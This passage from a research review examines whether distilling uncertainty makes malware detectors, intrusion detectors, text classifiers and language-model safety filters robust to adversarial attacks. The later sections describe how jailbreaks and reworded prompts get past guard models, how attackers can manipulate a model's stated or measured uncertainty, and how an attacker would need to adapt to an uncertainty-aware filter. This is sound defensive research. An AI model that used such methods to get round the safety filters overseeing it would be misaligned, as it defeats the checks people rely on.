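Papernot and McDaniel's procedure doesn't depend on images, but some of the reasons for expecting it to work do.

| Step or assumption | Outside images |
|---|---|
| Dropout passes | Work on any network with dropout |
| Relabelling by variance | Same formula, but one extreme input can distort every label |
| Outlier class | Needs only one more output, but rejections may be expensive |
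| Adversarial examples within a norm budget | Need replacing with valid edits |
| Larger changes make an input look stranger | Often false |

In their MNIST experiment, Papernot and McDaniel dropped 20% of the input values and half of the units after the last convolution, and found little benefit beyond about 20 passes. On DREBIN, dropping 20% of the inputs would remove about 10 of an average app's 48 features but could not add any, because dropout only sets values to zero. The attacker in Grosse and colleagues' experiment only adds features, so input dropout would not produce the kind of change that attacker makes. Dropout in later layers might still detect some of these changes.

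The relabelling formula divides each variance by the largest in the training set. One DREBIN app has 9,661 features, about 200 times the average. If variance grows in proportion to the number of features, as it does when dropout acts on the inputs of a linear model with weights of similar size, the average app would have 0.5% of the maximum variance. With α = 0.9, its label would give the outlier class a probability of only 0.0045, so the student would in effect be training on hard labels. Capping the variance at a high percentile was an optional improvement for digits but looks necessary here.

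Large changes made MNIST digits strange enough to reject, but malware that borrows features from benign apps may look more normal as the change grows. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) argues that malware detectors should reject programs they are uncertain about, because altered malware falls into sparse regions of the data, where ordinary detectors often label it benign with over 99% confidence. Some alterations probably do move malware into sparse regions, but adding code from benign apps does not necessarily do so.

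### False alarms

Papernot and McDaniel's student model rejected fewer than 1% of legitimate digits, but even a 1% false positive rate can be impractical for intrusion detection. Suppose a detector with an outlier class has that rate and handles a million benign events a day. It would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, checking them would take 833 hours, a full day's work for about 104 analysts. If the network also received 100 malicious events a day and the detector caught them all, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

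In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) aim for a false positive rate of 0.01%, because a false detection can make antivirus software remove a critical system file. In the example above, that rate would give 100 false alarms a day, and half of all alarms would be real. MNIST is too small to test whether a defence reaches such a rate, since 0.01% of its 10,000 test digits is one digit.

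If a detector raises an alarm for both "malicious" and "outlier", an attacker has to be classified as "benign" to evade it, just as without the outlier class. Lowering the alarm threshold of an ordinary detector also makes this harder, so an outlier class is only worth adding if it catches more attacks than the lower threshold at the same number of false alarms.

### Defensive distillation on malware

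Grosse and colleagues distilled networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. They measured how often the attack made a network accept malware that it had previously detected. Without distillation, the rate was between 63% and 69%, depending on the share of malware in the training batches. Distillation lowered it to around 40%, and to 38.5% in the best case.

However, the distilled networks missed considerably more unaltered malware, and in one case the false positive rate rose from 4% to 6.4%. That would mean 24,000 more false alarms per million benign apps.

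The improvement may also be due to gradient masking. The attack was a version of JSMA that repeatedly adds the feature whose gradient most favours "benign", and it stops if no available feature has a positive gradient. A gradient that rounds to zero therefore counts as a success for the defence. The paper appeared in June 2016, before Carlini and Wagner showed how to restore such gradients. The usual argument about soft labels is also weaker here, because with only two classes a soft label shows how confident the teacher was but not which wrong classes resemble the right one.

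Stokes and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 2.4 million Windows files. They ran each file in an emulator and recorded its behaviour as 50,000 binary features. Their attacks changed up to 20 features by switching off signs of malware, switching on signs of benign software, or alternating between the two. They did not rewrite any malware and assumed that an attacker could do the same harm without the removed features.

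Distillation at T = 10 made the attacks succeed much less often than at T = 2, without reducing accuracy much. But these attacks also ranked features by the gradients of the output probabilities, so they may have had the same numerical problem. Stokes and colleagues attribute the gain to a smoother network. Their results are some evidence against this, because they also expected weight decay to make the network smoother, yet the attacks succeeded more often with weight decay than with no defence.

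A majority vote among three or five networks protected better than distillation, but it takes more computation at every prediction. Ensemble distillation was designed for this situation, though Stokes and colleagues did not try it.

More recent work hardens malware detectors by retraining them on altered programs. Grosse and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, but adding 100 adversarial apps to one network's training lowered the attack's success rate only from 73% to 67%, so distillation looked like the better defence at the time. *How to Train your Antivirus* used valid program modifications and reports that its model went from vulnerable to fully robust against the attacks it tested.

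### Random forests for botnet traffic

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019) adapted defensive distillation to random forests because forests often outperform neural networks at intrusion detection. If 69 of 100 trees in the teacher forest classify a connection as malicious, the connection's label becomes 0.69. A second forest, the student, learns to predict this number and raises an alarm when its prediction rounds to 1.

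The experiments used recorded traffic from six botnet families (networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely). The attacks made malicious connections slightly longer or added junk data, neither of which stops the botnet from working fully. The 15 choices of features, nine sizes of change and six botnets gave 810 test sets. The table shows the average share of malicious connections that each detector caught.

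| Detector | Unaltered traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary forest, retrained with some altered traffic | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Distilled forest | 97.5% | 51.5% |

The student did clearly better than the ordinary forest on 759 of the 810 test sets and about as well on the rest. Gradient masking can't explain this, since the attacks used no gradients. The result is the most encouraging one for distillation outside images, but the student still missed almost half of the altered connections.

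It isn't clear that the soft labels caused the gain. The teacher labelled the same data it had trained on, and forests tend to vote almost unanimously on their training data, so many labels were probably close to 0 or 1. The student was also a regression forest, which predicts a number, whereas the ordinary detector predicted a class. Training a regression forest on the original labels of 0 and 1 would separate the two effects, but Apruzzese and colleagues did not report this test.

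Apruzzese and colleagues also fixed their attacks in advance. They dismiss Carlini and Wagner's threat model as unrealistic because it gives the attacker complete control of the detector, but transfer attacks on the original defence did not need that control. A modest adaptive test would let the attacker train a similar forest and choose, for each connection, whichever of the 135 changes best evades that forest.

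The vote share contains some measured uncertainty. Each tree gives a single answer, so a label of 0.69 also records how much the trees disagree. The label can't show whether the disagreement comes from an ambiguous connection or an unfamiliar one, and the final rounding discards it anyway.

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) tests a defence that combines the outputs of several detectors, without distillation. Undefended, four types of detector caught between 49% and 64% of altered traffic on average. Combining outputs with a Bayesian rule raised these averages to between 60% and 70%, but for one pairing of attacker and detector the detection rate fell from 50% to 39%.

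### Text classifiers

Soll and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to sort news items into four categories and to classify Amazon film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack goes through the words in order of gradient, starting with the most influential. It deletes adverbs and inserts or replaces other words using synonyms, common typos and words typical of one class. The table gives the range over distillation temperatures from 10 to 40.

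| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

The attacker needed somewhat more changes, but the median was still only two for news and rose from three to four for reviews. On reviews, distillation lowered accuracy by at least six points, which is too large a loss for so little protection.

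Soll and colleagues suggest that gradient masking hardly affects this attack because the attack uses gradients only to decide which word to try first. If a defence made every gradient a billion times smaller, the order of the words would stay the same. The attack on Android apps also used gradients only for ranking, but it stopped when no gradient was positive.

Soll and colleagues report that they trained the teacher normally and raised the temperature only to compute the labels. This should avoid the inflated logits of the original defence, so there may have been little masking to begin with. If so, the experiment was a fairly direct test of whether soft labels make a text classifier more robust, and the result was negative.

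Compressing a text model can make it easier to attack. *RoSearch* (2021) distilled smaller students from BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, and attacked them by replacing words. The students were less robust than BERT, which was not robust either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods, distillation from robust teachers and distillation on adversarial examples. Both are closer to the methods that helped with images.

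### Distillation and uncertainty since then

Distillation is still common in intrusion detection, mostly to fit detectors onto small devices. *Optimising Intrusion Detection Systems in Cloud-Edge Continuum with Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reduces a network from 56,518 parameters to 14,406 using soft labels at T = 5, and evaluates its accuracy and communication overhead. *Lightweight Intrusion Detection in IoT via SHAP-Guided Feature Pruning* (2025) chooses its temperature by classification performance on unaltered validation data, so the choice gives no information about robustness. *Unlearning to Protect* (2026) distils a reinforcement learning model, also to save computation.

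The original defence also still has a good reputation, although the evidence for it no longer holds. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) supports defensive distillation with the 2015 figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which come from tests against an attack that Carlini and Wagner later repaired.

Researchers have measured uncertainty in malware detectors without distilling it. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) found that ensembles and Bayesian methods caught more malware at very low false positive rates. It says the extra computation they need at prediction time may limit their use on devices with few resources. A distilled student would avoid most of that computation, which is a practical reason to try uncertainty distillation here even if it gives no protection against attacks.

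Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, combined four Android malware detectors with six ways of estimating confidence, including Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. The estimates helped when the test apps were newer than the training apps or came from another source, but they became useless under evasion attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that predictive uncertainty is not an effective way to detect adversarial malware. There is no obvious reason why a student model trained to reproduce these estimates would do better.

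## Transferring uncertainty into language models and safety filters

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes, so a teacher can pass on its uncertainty as a few numbers per input. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Since 2024, researchers have distilled uncertainty about an answer's meaning into students that detect wrong answers with a fraction of the usual computation. Others have distilled large safety filters into small ones, mostly to save computation. None of this work tests distilled uncertainty against an attacker who adapts to it, although attackers can manipulate the uncertainty of ordinary language models.

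### Uncertainty about meaning

Suppose a language model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" a third of the time each. The entropy over these strings is 1.10 nats, the same as for a classifier that assigns equal probability to three classes, yet all three answers mean the same thing. Token probabilities combine uncertainty about an answer's content with uncertainty about its wording. They can also be high for a false answer if the wording is predictable.

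Semantic entropy measures only the uncertainty about content. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits the measure to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023. In its simplest form, the calculation has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to the question, usually 5 to 10.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate model trained to judge this.
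3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares of the N answers.

If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0, even if their wording differs.

High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate a lack of knowledge, because a model asked to name any prime number may give ten different correct answers. Like predictive entropy, semantic entropy combines data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty. It also misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same false answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0.

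Sampling several answers per question takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) achieves the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average, and a distilled student needs no extra answers.

### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on a language model's hidden states, its internal activations at a given token. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy of those answers, and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from a single hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The team reports that hard labels (high or low) worked well compared with soft ones.

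One experiment gives fairly good evidence that the probe measures uncertainty and not just the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. On one dataset, however, some of its success probably came from recognising yes-no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low entropy.

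On familiar tasks, the semantic entropy probe detected wrong answers about as well as a probe trained directly on whether answers were correct. On unfamiliar tasks, the semantic entropy probe scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model. The score is the percentage chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. Neither probe matched methods that sample ten extra answers.

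A probe reduces the sampled answers to one number, much as extended defensive distillation reduced the dropout passes to one outlier probability. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep more of the information. They sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network learns to predict the distribution of these vectors from the language model's hidden state at the end of the question. It outputs a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks, unlike the single Dirichlet in Malinin and colleagues' method.

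The table gives the same kind of detection score, averaged over seven language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Extra answers per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 80.4 | 66.3 |
| Spread of the answer vectors | 32 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 75.9 | 62.8 |
| Probe trained on correctness | None | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Student of the distribution | None | 70.8 | 62.3 |

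The student does about as well as the spread of the 32 vectors it learned from. On TriviaQA it does slightly better, which Phillips and colleagues attribute partly to questions that the language model always gets wrong in the same way. The spread is zero on these questions, but the student can still assign them some uncertainty. Semantic entropy beats the spread by more than ten points on TriviaQA, so the choice of what to distil matters more here than how well the student copies it.

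The predicted distribution can also be used to check a finished answer. It scored 89.5 to 98.9 at distinguishing a model's own answers from random answers to other questions, but only 51.9 to 61.6 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Phillips and colleagues suggest using it to detect answers that an attacker has planted in a cache. An attacker would presumably plant an answer that fits the question, which is much harder to detect than a random one.

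### Stated confidence and distilled ensembles

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained language models to state their confidence in words. Prompting alone worked badly. For example, on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, Llama-3B was right 68.4% of the time when it stated the lowest confidence but only 65.1% when it stated the highest.

The method samples 100 answers from a model for each of 20,000 questions and records how often each answer occurs. It fits a curve that converts these frequencies into the observed chance of being correct, then divides the result into five levels from "very low" to "very high". The same model then trains on its own answers with the level added. On SocialIQA, Llama-3B's detection score was 78.4, compared with 60.1 for a semantic clustering method that samples 20 answers per question. Without the fitted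 curve, the score was 68.0. The gain was much smaller for Ministral-8B, which scored 63.2 against 60.3.

The comparison somewhat favours the distilled model, because fitting the curve requires the correct answers to the training questions, which semantic clustering does not need. Hager and colleagues leave open whether the stated confidence stays reliable on other kinds of questions, and adversarial prompts would probably be an even harder test.

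Ensemble distribution distillation also works on language models, at least when they classify text. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) ran Mistral 7B with several differently worded prompts and trained a student to reproduce the spread of predictions as a Dirichlet distribution. The student was 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher, and its calibration error was lower on three of four datasets. In the best case, the student's error was 4.2%, compared with 19.4% for the teacher, but on YouTube comments it was 9.7%, compared with 3.1%.

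The same student, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 82 at recognising film reviews as unfamiliar, while the teacher scored 40, which is worse than guessing. Nemani and colleagues point out that a student can't get such an improvement from its teacher, and attribute it to early stopping and the regularising effect of the Dirichlet. A student's good detection score is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's uncertainty caused it.

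The choice of loss can also prevent the student from learning the teacher's uncertainty. Some methods for distilling text generators use the reverse KL divergence, which rewards the student for concentrating on the teacher's most likely outputs. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* argues that this improves the text but makes the student overconfident, because it removes variation that represents knowledge uncertainty.

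Monte Carlo dropout can also provide uncertainty estimates, but some language models come with dropout disabled. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) turns it back on to measure knowledge uncertainty for each token. Gal and Ghahramani's argument applied to networks trained with dropout, so it's less clear what the measured spread means in models trained without it.

### Soft and hard labels in safety filters

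A safety filter, or guard model, classifies a user's prompt or a language model's response as safe or unsafe. Many guards are language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, too many to run on a phone.

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Guard-3 into a student with 435 million parameters, using extra synthetic training examples. The student's average F1 score was 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for the teacher; F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The loss gave equal weight to the teacher's output and the dataset's own label. They varied the temperature of the teacher's logits and got the best results with hard labels, which they used in all their experiments. As in malware detection, soft labels are less useful here because there are only two classes.

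By contrast, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that a student trained on the logits of the same 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 1.3 points higher in F1 than with standard fine-tuning. But that baseline used no teacher, so the teacher's hard labels might have helped as much. The student also had higher false positive rates than the teacher across nine comparisons, at 7.2% to 13.5% against 2.3% to 6.0%. Storing the student's weights in four bits may explain part of the difference.

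Two later projects distil guard models in different ways. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) uses the KL divergence or a similar distance to transfer the behaviour of guard models to a language model on a device. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small filters on hard labels from Llama Guard 3 8B. This was the best of the candidate teachers, but its F1 score, averaged over the categories of harm, was only 51.7%, and the filters can't learn from hard labels which of its decisions were doubtful.

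Soft labels may even reduce safety when the student is a chatbot rather than a filter. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which distillation from logits reduced safety about 50% more than distillation from the teacher's written responses. The experimenters linked the loss partly to higher knowledge uncertainty about individual tokens.

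Lee and colleagues measured how well their student model classifies and ranks inputs. They did not measure calibration, such as whether predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, so their preference for hard labels is not evidence about how those labels affect calibration.

### Calibration on ordinary and adversarial prompts

Large guard models are poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on public benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error of any guard was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Llama-Guard-3 had errors of 16.1% for prompts and 24.0% for responses, and a student that copied its probabilities perfectly would have the same errors.

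They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety restrictions. WildGuard, one of the strongest guards, had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts but a calibration error of 34.9%. If both figures use the standard definitions, an F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the predictions were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the calibration error. The rest must come from predictions that were right more often than their confidence suggested. A system that sent every low-confidence prompt to a human reviewer would then waste much of the reviewer's time on prompts that WildGuard had classified correctly.

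A newer comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) still finds that strong classifiers, such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, can have unreliable confidence. The paper's own guard had the lowest average calibration error, 8.75%. The paper also counts wrong predictions made with over 90% confidence, which matter more for a filter than the average error.

A filter can have zero calibration error and still miss every attack. Suppose it receives 990 harmless prompts and 10 attacks, and labels all of them safe with 99% confidence. It is right 99% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) therefore measures how confident prompt-injection detectors are when they miss an attack. (Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads.) The paper's attacker only rewords the attacks and has no access to the detector's internals, which the paper describes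 as deliberately weaker than an adaptive attack.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a text can also change a guard's score, and that scores varied more in smaller guards. This is a concern for distillation, which is used here to make guards smaller. The paper's training method made scores more consistent across paraphrases and improved calibration.

*ProbGuard* (2026) comes closest to combining distillation, calibration and attacks. It trains a guard to predict a risk level computed from the output probabilities of the language model it protects, and checks the predictions on 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. It also includes an attack set of two groups of 100 harmful prompts. This set is useful for checking known attacks, but it can't replace testing against an attacker who searches for prompts that this guard rates as low-risk.

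Lee and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacks matters. Their student and its teacher both detected many well-known jailbreaks but did badly on one family of encoded prompts. Further training on examples from that family largely fixed the problem in the student.

### Manipulating a language model's uncertainty

Attackers can change a language model's uncertainty as well as its answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered prompts and jailbreaks can seriously distort the confidence that models state in words. Most of the defences it tested were ineffective or made the problem worse. Hager and colleagues' models also state their confidence in words, so they would need testing against the same attacks.

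*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) shows that attackers can also manipulate a model's measured uncertainty. By tampering with the model, they can make it highly uncertain about chosen multiple-choice questions while its uncertainty about others stays low. This requires more access than writing a prompt, but it could affect distillation because a student would learn the altered uncertainty from its teacher.

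An attacker can bring semantic entropy to zero without access to the model's training, by using a prompt that makes the model give the same wrong answer every time. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty similarly made nearly every pass agree on the wrong class. A distilled probe might do better on such prompts if it has learned to recognise difficult questions, or it might do worse because it lacks the randomness of sampling.

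*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers could exploit well-calibrated confidence scores, but leaves it to future work. Its main finding is that ordinary reinforcement learning makes even well-calibrated models overconfident in their decisions. A teacher trained this way would need recalibration before its confidence was worth distilling.

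### What has been tested together

The table shows which parts of the question each group of experiments covers.

| Work | Distilled uncertainty? | Attack? | Adapted to the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues, Hager and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No, hard labels | Known jailbreaks | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Known jailbreaks | No |
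| *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *ProbGuard* | Partly, a risk level from output probabilities | Two sets of 100 harmful prompts | Not by searching against the guard, as far as the attack set indicates |

The missing experiment would train three small safety filters with the same architecture, prompts and teacher, but different labels. The teacher could be one large guard run with several differently worded instructions, as in Nemani and colleagues' work. This table shows the labels for two prompts and five runs of the teacher.

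| Teacher's probability of "unsafe" | Hard label | Soft label | Label with distilled uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | Safe | 0.26 | 0.26, with 0.36 bits of knowledge uncertainty |
| 0.26 in all five runs | Safe | 0.26 | 0.26, with none |

Only the third student can learn that the teacher's runs disagreed about the first prompt. It would refuse a prompt if either the probability of "unsafe" or the knowledge uncertainty was too high, while the other two students would use only the probability.

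The experimenters would then set the students' thresholds so that they all refused the same share of harmless prompts, say 1%. Without this step, the third student could look more robust just because it refused more prompts. With 10,000 harmless prompts, the standard error of a 1% refusal rate is about 0.1 percentage points.

Each student would face an attacker with the same computation and full knowledge of its refusal rule. Against the third student, the attack would have to lower the uncertainty as well as the probability of "unsafe". Using an attack designed for the other two would repeat the mistake that made several earlier defences look strong. People would also need to check that each altered prompt still asked for something harmful, since an attack can get past a filter by making the request innocent.

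The main result would be the share of harmful prompts that each student accepted. In image classification, a robust teacher usually adds 0.5 to 6 percentage points, so the test would need enough prompts to detect a gain of that size. With 2,000 harmful prompts and an acceptance rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 1.6 points, or less if both are tested on altered versions of the same prompts.

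Two more tests would make the result easier to interpret. Running the attacks built for each student on the other two would help reveal gradient masking. Running them on the teacher would show whether the teacher's runs disagree about adversarial prompts. If they don't, the third student can't learn anything useful from their disagreement, even with a better distillation method.
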